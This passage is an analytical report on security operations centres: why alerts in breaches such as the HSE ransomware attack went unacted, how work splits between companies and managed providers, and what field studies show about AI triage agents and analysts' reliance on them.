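The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health service, which has 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. Its board commissioned PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) after ransomware disabled most of its systems. The HSE had no SOC and only about 15 people in security roles, two of them students.

On March 18, 2021, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. On March 31, the HSE's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and the password-stealing tool Mimikatz on the same workstation. The HSE had set the software only to monitor, so it did not block them. Nobody investigated. The attacker then did little until May 7, when, according to the US health department, the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers. By May 12 the attacker had also reached seven hospitals.

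This time people did respond to several of the warnings:

- On May 10, a specialist hospital asked its security provider whether Cobalt Strike alerts on its network were a concern. The provider said the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. In fact, the software had failed to quarantine the files.
- On May 12, the HSE's own provider escalated alerts on two servers and asked for full antivirus scans. The HSE ran them the same day.
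- Also on May 12, another hospital found malicious activity and asked the HSE about two network addresses. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, identifies it as Beaumont Hospital. The HSE found that the addresses belonged to its own servers but wrongly concluded that the attack had spread from the hospital to the HSE.
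- On May 13, the HSE's provider reported threats that nobody had dealt with on at least 16 systems, dating back to May 7. The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers.

The attacker started the ransomware at about 1 a.m. the next day. The HSE switched off all its IT systems, and 31 hospitals canceled some services. Recovery took more than four months, even though the attacker released the decryption key after six days.

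A scan or a restart might be a reasonable response to trouble on one server. Together, the warnings showed someone moving through the whole health network, but no team was monitoring all of it. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* also reports that PwC found the HSE lacked the expertise to understand the alerts.

### The five answers

| Case | Did a tool raise an alert? | Did anyone see it? | Did they classify it correctly? | Did they connect it to other evidence? | Did someone with authority act? |
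|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | Yes, two products did | It reached the SOC; unclear who read it | Unclear; possibly taken for a false positive | Apparently not | Only after the Justice Department called |
| HSE, 2021 | Yes, from March 31 | Not effectively in March; yes in May | No | No; the HSE misread the hospital's warning | Only after the ransomware started |
| Capita, 2023 | Yes, within ten minutes | Disputed for the first two days | Rated high; the ICO says it should have become critical | Partly; the password theft led to escalation | Yes, after 58 hours, but on one laptop |
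| 3CX, 2023 | Yes, on customers' machines | Yes | No, 3CX called it a false positive | Only after CrowdStrike's report | Yes, after a week |
| US agency, 2024 | Yes, on July 15 | No | Nobody classified it | Only after July 31 | Yes, after later alerts |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Not promptly | No, the software rated it too low | Yes, the software did | Yes, after a delay |

Better detection would not have been enough in any of these cases. An organization can also succeed at one step, as Hugging Face did when it connected the evidence, and still lose time at the next.

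### Unread alerts and unconnected alerts

In some of these failures, a person or program had enough information for a limited task but did not complete it. In others, people completed their tasks, but nobody saw that several signals belonged to one attack. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether someone who saw only one alert would have known what to do.

At Capita, an analyst with only the alert and its playbook could have had the laptop isolated on the first morning. Software might have done it too, since the maker of Capita's EDR advertised that it could quarantine a machine with one click. A working bounded component would probably have been enough.

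After 12:21, the attacker had an administrator account, so isolating the laptop left other ways into the network. Because of the delay, a task that one component with a limited role could have handled now required someone to judge the attack as a whole. Capita's playbook told analysts to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone checked the wider network after the laptop was offline. Capita reconnected the laptop on March 28 after a clean antivirus scan. The theft began nearly five days after the isolation, so a wider investigation on March 24 might still have prevented it.

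The US agency had less room for error because the attackers were already running Stowaway on the web server on July 14, a day before the missed alert. If an analyst had read the alert and isolated only the first GeoServer, the attackers would have kept the web server, which had no EDR to reveal them, and the second GeoServer would have remained open to the same attack. Analysts needed to read the alert and also investigate how the attackers had entered and where else they could be.

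In Ireland, the HSE failed to act on the March 31 alert. Investigators found no significant activity by the attacker between April 1 and May 6, and on May 7 he installed more malware on the same workstation. The HSE therefore had 37 days in which isolating one computer might have stopped the attack. That might not have been enough, because similar phishing e-mails had infected other workstations, although investigators found no evidence that those infections contributed. By May 13, the main failure was that nobody had connected the evidence from different machines. The HSE had run every scan its provider asked for, but scanning more servers one at a time would not have shown where the attacker was coming from.

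In the Target breach, automatic deletion would have removed the software that sent out the card data, but the attackers still controlled the payment terminals and could have tried again. Symantec and FireEye had flagged the same server about two days apart. A simple correlation rule could have linked their warnings, but an analyst would still have had to take the combined alert seriously.

Every organization in the table except Hugging Face and 3CX missed an early chance to act on a single machine. At 3CX, the limited component on customers' computers worked, at least by SentinelOne's account, but the company itself got the diagnosis wrong. These cases are stronger evidence for faster triage and more automatic isolation than for adding a central decision-maker. But automation also has drawbacks that investigators seldom have reason to discuss in breach reports. If the HSE had set its antivirus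 software to block suspicious programs on every server, a false alarm might have interrupted a hospital's laboratory system.

### Hindsight and unreported successes

An investigator who knows that a breach occurred can search the logs for the alert that mattered, but the analyst on duty saw it among many others without knowing which one was important. In the week that the 3CX attack became public, Microsoft's Defender software labeled many links to Zoom meetings as malicious. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute contrasts the two events because the Zoom alerts, unlike those for 3CX, were false. A company that automatically blocked whatever its security software flagged would have stopped the compromised 3CX program, but also many of its own Zoom meetings.

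Galea's first suspicion was therefore more reasonable than it now appears. He told The Register that such alerts were not unusual for internet telephone programs, and he may well have been right about most of them. 3CX's avoidable mistake was relying on a test that was unlikely to reveal a compromised program.

Capita's SOC missed its one-hour target for about three-quarters of high-priority alerts from November to March, and presumably very few of those delays ended in a large theft. Before the theft, a manager who had seen no harm from the first hundred late responses could easily have come to regard them as normal. The ICO's evidence strongly suggests that the delay mattered on March 22, but another company cannot use it to estimate how much each late response adds to its own risk.

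Selection bias is a more serious problem when judging SOCs from such cases. Regulators rarely investigate an attack that a SOC stopped on the first laptop, and the company has little reason to publicize it. If alerts helped a company stop 98 of 100 intrusions and the other two became public, someone who read only the public reports would think the company's response to alerts always failed. The cases also exclude attacks that raised no alert, so readers can't tell from them whether poor detection or poor response causes more breaches.

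The Irish review is unusual because it includes two organizations that acted on their alerts. Beaumont Hospital called in incident responders on May 12, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. The attacker had already opened files there, but PwC does not list Beaumont among the hospitals where they ran the ransomware. Ireland's Department of Health received a warning from its security provider on May 13. It contacted the national cybersecurity center and hired responders, who installed EDR on most of its systems. The EDR blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them.

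Both organizations quickly gave the problem to people who could investigate an entire network, whereas the specialist hospital accepted reassurance about individual alerts and lost systems to the ransomware. The comparison suggests that prompt investigation can work even when an attacker is already inside. It is not a controlled test, since the organizations had different systems and providers, and the attacker may not have tried equally hard against each.

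## What is lost when detection and response belong to different companies?

In the Irish breach, the health service's security provider reported the threats it found, but the health service had to act on them. When an outside company watches for attacks, every serious alert must pass between organizations, and evidence can get lost, as it can between tiers inside one SOC. The two organizations also have different knowledge and powers, and a mistake harms one more than the other.

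### Three ways to divide the work

Some managed providers only forward alerts. Others also investigate them, and some may contain attacks on the customer's systems. Contracts vary, but the usual division looks like this:

| | Forwards alerts | Also investigates | May also contain attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | The customer holds it; the provider sees what it needs to raise alerts | The provider can search it too | The provider can search it and open the customer's machines remotely |
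| Knowledge of normal activity | Customer | Mostly the customer; the provider learns from past cases | Mostly the customer; the provider learns from past cases |
| Authority to act | Customer | Customer, who may approve actions case by case | Provider, within agreed limits |
| Liability to regulators and the public | Mainly the customer | Mainly the customer | Mainly the customer |
| What the customer might blame the provider for | Late or missing alerts | Wrong verdicts as well | Harmful or neglected containment as well |

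One company may offer several ways of dividing the work with its customers. Sophos' *MDR threat response*, a guide for customers of the security company's managed service, describes three modes. In Notify Only, Sophos notifies the customer and does limited investigation. In Collaborate, it investigates but needs written authorization before it responds. In Authorize, it contains the attack and tells the customer afterwards. Sophos says customers can also bar its staff from remotely accessing sensitive devices, so a hospital could let the provider isolate office laptops but not laboratory machines.

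Most organizations with a SOC keep at least part of the work. These percentages come from the counts in Crowley's 2025 survey:

| Task | Own staff only | Provider only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and escalating alerts | 59% | 12% | 29% |
| Monitoring and detection | 62% | 9% | 30% |
| Incident response | 63% | 6% | 31% |
| Remediation | 72% | 4% | 24% |

Crowley calls incident response the most internally managed function, but by his own counts organizations keep remediation in-house more often. The survey probably understates outsourcing among small companies, since a company with no security staff is unlikely to answer questions about its SOC. The answer "both" can also refer to anything from a provider that covers nights to one that helps only in emergencies.

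### A login from abroad at 2:10 a.m.

Suppose the company in the laptop case pays a provider to watch its systems. Early on a Saturday, someone logs in to an administrator's account from Portugal, a country nobody at the company has logged in from before. They create a second administrator account and start copying the customer database to an outside server.

An intruder with a stolen password might do all of this, but so might the contractor in Lisbon whom the IT department has hired to move the database that weekend. Nobody has told the provider about the move.

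If the provider sends a ticket with only the words "suspicious administrator login from Portugal", a sleepy IT manager may remember the migration and reply that all is well. But an attacker who had read the administrator's e-mail could have chosen that weekend deliberately. The manager needs details that would differ between a migration and a theft:

| The ticket should include | How the customer can use it |
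|---|---|
| The account, the source address and the time, with its time zone | Compare them with the contractor's account, location and hours |
| What the account did next, including the address of the outside server | Check the address against the migration plan |
| What the provider has checked and what it cannot see | Look at records that only the company has |
| One direct question: did you authorize a copy of the database to this server tonight? | Answer without guessing what the provider needs to know |
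| The proposed action and its side effects | Weigh a possible theft against a half-moved database |
| A deadline, and what the provider will do if nobody replies | Know the consequences of not replying |

The server's address is the most useful item here. If it is not in the plan, the manager should have the accounts disabled, even though the migration is real. If the address is in the plan, he can call the contractor on a number the company already had to confirm that the contractor is using the account.

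The company could have prevented the alarm by sending the provider the plan in advance. The provider could then have dismissed activity that matched the expected account, hours, source and destination. A broader exception, such as ignoring all administrator alerts that weekend, would have let an intruder use an administrator account unnoticed for two days.

### When nobody answers

*Challenges towards Building an effective Cyber Security Operations Centre* (2022) reports that most companies now share the work with a provider. It says the provider may monitor around the clock while the customer remains responsible for managing incidents, and that most of these customers work from nine to five. If nobody reads Saturday's ticket until Monday at 9:00, the copying can continue for nearly 55 hours. Even if someone at the customer answers, they may have little practice responding to incidents. In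 Crowley's survey, 48% of respondents said they used internal staff who respond to incidents as an ad hoc duty.

A provider that only forwards alerts can do nothing more that night. One that investigates can collect more evidence while the attacker steals the database. A provider with authority to contain attacks can disable both accounts within minutes, although it may lock out a genuine contractor in the middle of a job. It also needs working access before the attack starts, which the US agency in the GeoServer breach had not arranged for CISA.

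As a compromise, Sophos lets customers in Collaborate mode authorize it to act alone if it has tried to phone all their contacts and none acknowledges the threat. The word "acknowledges" leaves a gap, because a contact who answers and promises to look in the morning has arguably acknowledged the threat without deciding what to do. A clearer rule would let the provider act unless someone gives it a decision by a deadline.

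The customer should choose this rule beforehand and include it in its policy on who may disconnect technology, because the provider's own costs may lead it to a different decision. If locking out a genuine contractor would cost the customer $40,000 and losing the database would cost it $2 million, disabling the accounts is cheaper whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2%. But if the provider would have to pay that $40,000 for interrupting a migration, and its contract caps its liability for a theft at $100,000, waiting is cheaper for the provider until the chance of an attack exceeds 29%.

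### What the provider learns from other customers

The provider also has evidence that the company lacks. Suppose it puts the chance of an attack at 10%, then finds that the same Portuguese address logged in to another customer's administrator account on Thursday. This might happen in 30% of attacks but only 0.5% of genuine migrations, because two customers would have to have hired the same contractor. The chance of an attack would then rise to 87%. The company could not have found this connection in its own logs, although its IT manager might recognize the address as the contractor's.

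Providers also get more practice. If a company suffers one serious intrusion every five years, its staff get little experience, but a provider with 200 such customers would handle 40 a year. Gupta and Zhdanov's *Growth and Sustainability of Managed Security Services Networks* attributes the appeal of joining such a network to pooled risk and access to more resources and expertise. TechTarget lists early warnings of new threats among the advantages. Other organizations may benefit too. If the provider blocks the Portuguese address for all its customers, the next one may never have to deal with the attacker. Rowe (2007) investigates whether outsourcing has this wider benefit in *Will Outsourcing IT Security Lead to a Higher Social Level of Security?*

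Using the same provider can also link companies' risks. *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) models this problem and finds that a mandatory security standard makes the provider work harder but also encourages it to take on more clients, so more companies come to depend on the same systems. The danger is greatest when the provider is authorized to contain attacks, because someone who stole its credentials could disable accounts or access machines at every customer that had granted this authority.

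### Paying for work that nobody can see

A customer can rarely tell how hard its provider is working. After a quiet month, it cannot be sure whether the provider stopped every attack, nobody attacked, or an intruder got in unnoticed. *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* recommends paying providers by performance in each period, so that they lose money if they secretly do less than they promised. But the customer can adjust the payment only after someone discovers the breaches.

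Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, study outsourcing when the provider has to discover breaches. They assume that neither the client nor the provider can perfectly observe whether a breach has occurred, and that finding one often takes specialized effort. They compare a contract that gives prevention and detection to one provider with one that splits them between different providers.

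With a single provider, they find a strong disincentive to put effort into detection. In an invented example, the provider has a 20% chance of letting a breach through each year and owes $200,000 for each one discovered. Better detection would cost it $30,000 a year and raise the share of breaches discovered from 40% to 80%. Its expected penalties would double from $16,000 to $32,000, so the improvement would cost it $46,000 a year in total. If each discovery saved the customer $1 million, better detection would save the customer $80,000 a year, but the provider would have no financial reason to invest in it.

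Using two providers reduces this problem, because the one that detects breaches no longer exposes its own failures. But Cezar and colleagues find that it also misaligns the providers' incentives with the customer's and loses the benefits of doing the two tasks together. For example, an engineer who maintains a firewall knows its weak points and so knows where to look for intruders. The split can leave the customer worse off than a single provider would. Cezar and colleagues propose another contract that they find better than both in several respects.

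These results come from a mathematical model, so they describe providers' incentives, not how often providers act on them. A provider that values its reputation may report breaches despite the penalty. The model also separates prevention from detection, whereas the company with the Portuguese login has separated detection from response. That company's provider has less to hide, but it loses almost nothing by sending a doubtful alert that takes the customer an hour to investigate. This incentive would add to the fear of blame that already leads some analysts to report too much. A provider that investigates for a fixed fee has the opposite incentive, because every hour it spends on an alert reduces its profit.

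Customers can also neglect their share of the work. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* shows that the usual refund-based contract cannot solve the problem when neither side can see the other's effort. A refund after a breach gives the provider a reason to work harder, but it also reduces the customer's loss, so the customer has less reason to patch servers or answer the phone at night.

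Another model, in *Managing Security Outsourcing in the Presence of Strategic Hackers*, adds an attacker who chooses his targets and ignores less valuable information, so the provider has no reason to protect all the information. In practice, the provider would need the customer to explain which information is valuable.

### Disputes over failed handoffs

There is little public evidence about failed handoffs. Neither company gains much by publicizing its mistakes, and accounts from lawsuits tend to be one-sided.

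The most relevant recent dispute followed a 2024 ransomware attack on CoWorx, an American staffing company. The insurer ACE paid more than $500,000 and sued two of CoWorx's suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025). One was Trustwave, its security provider. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Trustwave's software detected a security event four days after the attackers got in. Trustwave rated it "moderate", so it did not tell CoWorx. Five days later, the attackers encrypted the company's virtual machines. CoWorx had no backups of the encrypted files, so it had to buy the decryption tool.

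ACE argues that a higher rating would have given CoWorx time to investigate and back up its files. If so, the handoff failed before anyone wrote a ticket, because the rating determined whether CoWorx heard about the event. The right rating also depended on local facts that CoWorx was better placed to know, such as its missing backups. But these are the claims of an insurer trying to recover its money, and ACE also blames the other supplier, Congruity 360, for failing to set up multi-factor authentication.

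More such cases may follow. According to an article in the National Law Review, insurers now frequently ask for a customer's supplier contracts after an incident to see whether they can recover their costs. Early rulings have differed. Law360's *Judge* (2025) reports that a Delaware judge dismissed insurers' claims against an application provider after a ransomware attack. Bloomberg Law's *Northeast Spine Advances Data Breach Suit Against IT Provider* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New Jersey allowed a medical practice to pursue contract claims against its IT provider. Neither ruling decided whether a provider had mishandled an alert.

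An Australian case provides firmer evidence, but it concerns a provider's investigation rather than its alerts. In February 2022, a ransomware group attacked Medlab, a pathology business that Australian Clinical Labs (ACL) had recently bought. ACL asked its security provider, StickmanCyber, to investigate. That night, StickmanCyber described the group's threat to publish stolen data as "merely a scare tactic". ACL concluded that nobody had taken personal information, and repeated this after the Australian Cyber Security Centre contacted it in March. In June, 86 gigabytes of Medlab's data appeared on the dark web. The attackers had taken information about more than 223,000 people.

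In *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Halley (2025) ordered Australian Clinical Labs (ACL) to pay A$5.8 million. The judge held that it was unreasonable for ACL to rely solely on an outside firm, StickmanCyber, whose investigation ACL knew was limited. StickmanCyber had monitored only three of at least 127 affected computers and relied on a single firewall log, which it opened about four hours after the ransom demand arrived. Medlab's firewalls kept only one hour of records, so the evidence of the theft had probably gone by then. The judgment also cites an earlier ruling that a company cannot meet a duty to take reasonable steps simply by delegating it.

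The parties had agreed on the facts and the penalty, and StickmanCyber was not a party to the case, so the court did not test its account. Most of the penalty was for weak protection of the data, and A$800,000 was for the inadequate assessment. The Medlab manager ACL first put in charge of the response had no training in handling cyberattacks. A company that outsources an investigation still needs someone who knows to ask how many of the affected computers the provider has examined.

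## How do narrow AI triage agents change analysts' work?

An analyst who receives a verdict from an AI triage agent has to know what the agent examined for each alert, just as a company relying on an outside investigation has to know what the investigators examined.

A narrow triage agent makes one kind of decision, such as whether a reported e-mail is malicious. Unlike a playbook, it chooses its next lookup as it goes, using only the tools its makers have given it. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe one called the Companion, which they built at the University of South Florida for a university SOC. When an alert involves an outside internet address, the Companion typically works like this:

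1. It checks whether reputation services list the address as malicious.
2. It searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted the address around the time of the alert.
3. It looks up which device was using that machine's network address.
4. It finds the device's owner in the university's register.

It then drafts a report and stops. Microsoft sells a different kind of agent, which sorts the messages that employees report as phishing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this agent before its general release.

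| | Companion | Microsoft's phishing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An alert ticket | A reported e-mail |
| Output | Verdict, recommended action, evidence | Verdict and a short explanation |
| Can change | Nothing; all its tools are read-only | Closes messages it labels harmless |
| Human reviewer | Checks every report and closes the ticket | Checks only the messages it flags |

The Companion passes the four tests for a bounded component, even though the order of its lookups varies. Banstola and colleagues point out that a failed run does no more than waste an investigation. But a wrong report can do harm if it leads an analyst to close the alert for a real attack.

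### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 analysts in his trial did not. He assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 worked without AI and received their messages in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the flagged messages first.
- 59 received the messages in that same order but did not know that an agent had arranged them.

Each analyst classified 25 messages from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had judged 11 of the 93 malicious. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and finding a malicious message earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

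The agent had classified all 93 messages correctly, so Bono had to create errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching explanations that fitted the messages. Each analyst's queue contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm. These error rates roughly matched Microsoft's internal measurements, in which about 80% of the agent's warnings were right and it caught about 80% of malicious messages.

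In the best-known result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious messages per minute. They read all 25 messages, but Bono calculated this figure as if they had read only the flagged ones, because the product closes the rest. An analyst who skipped the 82 harmless messages and read only the 11 malicious ones would find about eight times as many per minute without working any faster or better. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this filtering and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. When he assumed that a fifth of messages were malicious and that the agent made mistakes at Microsoft's usual rate, the figure fell to 3.1 times.

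The 77% improvement in accuracy refers to the F1 score, which rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Analysts without AI found 79% of the malicious messages, but fewer than half of the messages they called malicious really were. Analysts with the agent could not raise false alarms in this calculation, because the agent had flagged no harmless messages for them to misjudge. The agent alone would have scored a perfect 1 on these 93 messages, but the analysts lowered the score by rejecting 12% of its correct warnings.

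With the agent's accuracy set at 80%, the F1 score was 0.77 and the analysts found 70% of malicious messages, compared with 79% in the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the agent's speed did not reduce protection. The trial was small and could have missed a modest loss of protection.

The planted mistakes show how the verdicts affected people's judgment:

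| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, planted mistake | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, planted mistake | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Bono says analysts did not simply accept the agent's warnings, since they were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept a false one. Each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so this is weak evidence. The last row shows a much clearer effect, with a wrong "harmless" verdict making analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack.

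Bono takes this as a reason not to have people review the messages that the agent clears, because they will usually agree with it. But people in the trial still caught 54% of the planted misses. Suppose employees report 1,000 messages, 118 of them malicious, and the agent is right at the 80% rates. It would clear about 880 messages, including 24 malicious ones. Analysts who spent two minutes on each cleared message and caught attacks at the trial's rate would find 13 in about 29 hours, or a little over two hours per attack. A company might consider that worthwhile for messages that ask for payments. In practice analysts might catch fewer, because attacks would be rarer among the cleared messages than they were in the trial.

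### Fourteen months in a university SOC

In the South Florida study, two doctoral students joined the SOC as tier 1 analysts, kept field notes and built the Companion around the work they were doing. The project lasted 14 months, but other analysts could use the Companion only in the last four. Managers gave access to experienced staff, all with at least six months at the SOC.

Banstola and colleagues examined 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of them, and compared each of the Companion's drafts with the analyst's final report. Analysts reused all of the draft's text in 35 cases and part of it in 63, together 91% of the tickets. They agreed with the verdict in only 67% of cases and kept the recommendation in 69%. They often filed the investigation almost unchanged but deleted the action it proposed.

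For the first four weeks, hardly anyone used the Companion. It reported lookup results as text, and analysts were unwilling to rely on them even though they were correct. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which removed any benefit. Analysts normally attached screenshots of lookup results to their own reports, so the researchers had the Companion's software open each page and take a screenshot.

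Use then rose from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later cases. The language model could have invented a sentence about a reputation service, but it could not create the image because it produced only text. An analyst could therefore confirm a result at a glance. The screenshots were probably not the only cause of the increase, since the researchers also improved the report's layout and analysts wrote their own instructions for the Companion. Analysts edited drafts less when the drafts followed their own instructions than when they followed the original ones.

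A screenshot proves what a lookup returned but not that the lookup was relevant. In one case, a computer contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's internet address. Some password-stealing programs use such sites, so the alert included a link to an example of such a program. The Companion looked up the example and reported the program as though it had been found on the computer. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine. The playbook that cleared the printing firm's message had a similar weakness, because its lookups were all accurate too.

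### What the analysts knew

The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same service, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Such connections are ordinary at a university where students run their own devices, though they would be suspicious in many companies. No tool available to the Companion recorded this. In 12 of the 108 cases, analysts also had to add details about a device, its user or the traffic because the lookups had found nothing.

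An engineer could add some of this knowledge to the Companion's instructions, such as a note that students often use the service. The note would save time, but it would also help an intruder who used the same service. The analysts' habit of closing these alerts carries the same risk, and nobody independently checked whether all 15 were harmless.

The analysts contradicted the Companion outright on seven tickets, closing them as benign after it had labeled them malicious. The researchers considered only the password-stealer case a clear error. Most of the others depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts saw no need to act.

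### How much time the Companion saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time on each ticket. The comparison depends on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Own estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes; up to an hour if novel |
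| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

The measured times include interruptions, so the real savings may be larger. But analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have picked those it handled well. A5 reported saving ten minutes per ticket, but A5's figures don't clearly support any saving. The researchers were also the analysts' colleagues, so some users may have been kinder in interviews. A2 said the Companion left more time to go into depth on a ticket, a benefit not reflected in minutes saved.

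### What analysts ask a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied a looser arrangement at eSentire, a managed security provider. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4 through a browser. They could ask anything, but the model could not search the internet or the SOC's systems.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 31% of analysts' queries to the model involved understanding, analyzing or writing commands, and 22% involved writing or editing text. Only 4% asked for a direct answer to a question such as "is this malicious?", according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from Australia's science agency. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and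 made the decisions themselves.

That is probably right, but the setup encouraged it. The model had no access to the rest of a case, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential information, so they had little reason to ask it for a verdict. Participation was voluntary, and a few people sent a large share of the queries. The Companion, by contrast, gave users a verdict with every draft, whether or not they wanted one.

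### How much evidence comes from real SOCs

The review by Ndichu and colleagues covers research on filtering, ranking, joining and explaining alerts. Only nine of its 87 core studies used real SOC data or took place in a working SOC. Another 65 relied on public test data or detailed simulations, and 13 had weaker evidence. The nine include Singh's study, DeepCASE and an earlier Microsoft trial with 149 novices, in which an AI assistant made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. Four of the nine share authors with the review. Excluding every study that does leaves five out of 82.

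The phishing trial and the South Florida study are not among the nine, and they fill different gaps. Bono used a control group but did not run the trial in a working SOC, while Banstola and colleagues studied a working SOC without a control group. Neither study measured how many attacks an organization missed before and after it introduced an agent. Results from one center also may not apply to another. Ndichu and colleagues found only one core study that tested a system in more than one environment, and the Companion was built for a single university's tools and habits.

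Centers are adopting AI tools without waiting for better evidence. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The 79% includes older kinds of machine learning, so fewer may have AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 38% used vendors' tools without customizing them, 31% customized them and 20% built their own. According to the survey report, analysts often adopt such tools individually, without rules for checking the results. Without those rules, how carefully an AI verdict is reviewed depends on each analyst's habits.

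### Do analysts rely on AI too much?

Many practitioners fear that analysts will rely too much on language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organizations who worked in SOCs and had used language models. Participants rated overreliance highest among five risks that the researchers described to them. One manager expected people to skip a review because the model had been right so far, then keep skipping reviews until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

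Explanations may not prevent this. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer. In Bono's trial, the analysts who missed 46% of the planted attacks had access to a plausible explanation for each wrong verdict.

Banstola and colleagues are more optimistic, because their analysts changed many verdicts and recommendations. One analyst also asked where a suspicious domain had come from and discovered that the Companion had made it up. But nearly all the changes made the reports less alarming. Analysts never added an action the Companion had not recommended, and the study's counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. All 38 may well have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but the study had no independent check that would have revealed a mistake.

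Most of Thurner's participants wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final decision to people. But this would give analysts more harmless alerts to read, which is the problem they hoped AI would solve.

### How new analysts would learn

Junior analysts have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that these agents take over. One of Thurner's interviewees compared the likely loss of skill to the decline of map reading, and feared a generation of analysts who could not work without AI. Some participants thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, but others thought the models were most useful for juniors. South Florida's managers avoided this conflict by giving the Companion only to experienced analysts, so the study provides no evidence about beginners.

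AI may also help junior analysts learn. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training system had made preparing new staff much faster, especially at an office in India with high turnover. The system generated exercises for each skill level, so nobody could pass by memorizing old questions. An engineer said juniors could ask a searchable assistant about unfamiliar systems instead of interrupting senior colleagues. Juniors may miss little when AI handles routine tickets, if Sundaramurthy's account of burnout is right that analysts learn little from repetitive work.

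In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found more of the malicious messages than their colleagues, by eight or nine percentage points, so beginners may not need the most help. He thinks they did better because juniors do more phishing triage in their daily jobs. If so, they could lose that advantage once an agent does most of the triage for them.

None of these studies followed beginners long enough to measure whether AI improved or weakened their skills. A center could find out by having new analysts handle some tickets without the agent and comparing their accuracy over several months. It could also ask them to record a verdict before they see the agent's. Singh and colleagues cite research in which delaying an AI's answer reduced overreliance but sometimes made people ignore good advice.

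A manager could use planted mistakes like Bono's to check reviewers of any experience. If an agent's drafts are nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything will look as accurate as one who reads carefully. To tell them apart, the manager could plant a few false "benign" drafts each month, see who approves them, and correct them before anyone closes the ticket.

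## Do AI investigators work better as one agent or as several limited roles?

An AI investigator does more than a narrow triage agent. It decides what to look up about an alert, interprets the results and judges whether they point to an attack. Developers can give this work to one agent or divide it among several with limited roles. The divided systems have scored higher in published comparisons. But in the most detailed study, one of the limited agents, working alone at less than a fifth of the cost, scored almost as high as the full system, probably because it had good instructions.

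### One login under two designs

Suppose an AI investigator had received the alert about the administrator login from Portugal. After that login, someone created a second administrator account and began copying the customer database. A single agent might look up the login's address, notice the new account, search for what that account did next and write a verdict. It would choose each search based on the last result, and everything it read would stay in one context, the text that a language model works from.

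*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents instead. One agent decides which of seven workflows apply to an alert. Each workflow has its own agent, which runs preset checks. For example, one looks for logins more than 500 miles apart that are too close together in time for someone to have travelled between them, and another escalates any new account with elevated privileges. A final agent combines the findings and must escalate the alert if any workflow does. The Portuguese login would reach a person even if it belonged to the contractor, because the new account is an administrator's.

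Wei's group tested three designs on investigations from working SOCs. A high F1 means few misses and few false alarms. Tokens are the word fragments a model processes, and they largely determine its cost.

| | One agent without tools | One agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for alerts that needed action | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Tokens per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Median time | 28 seconds | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |

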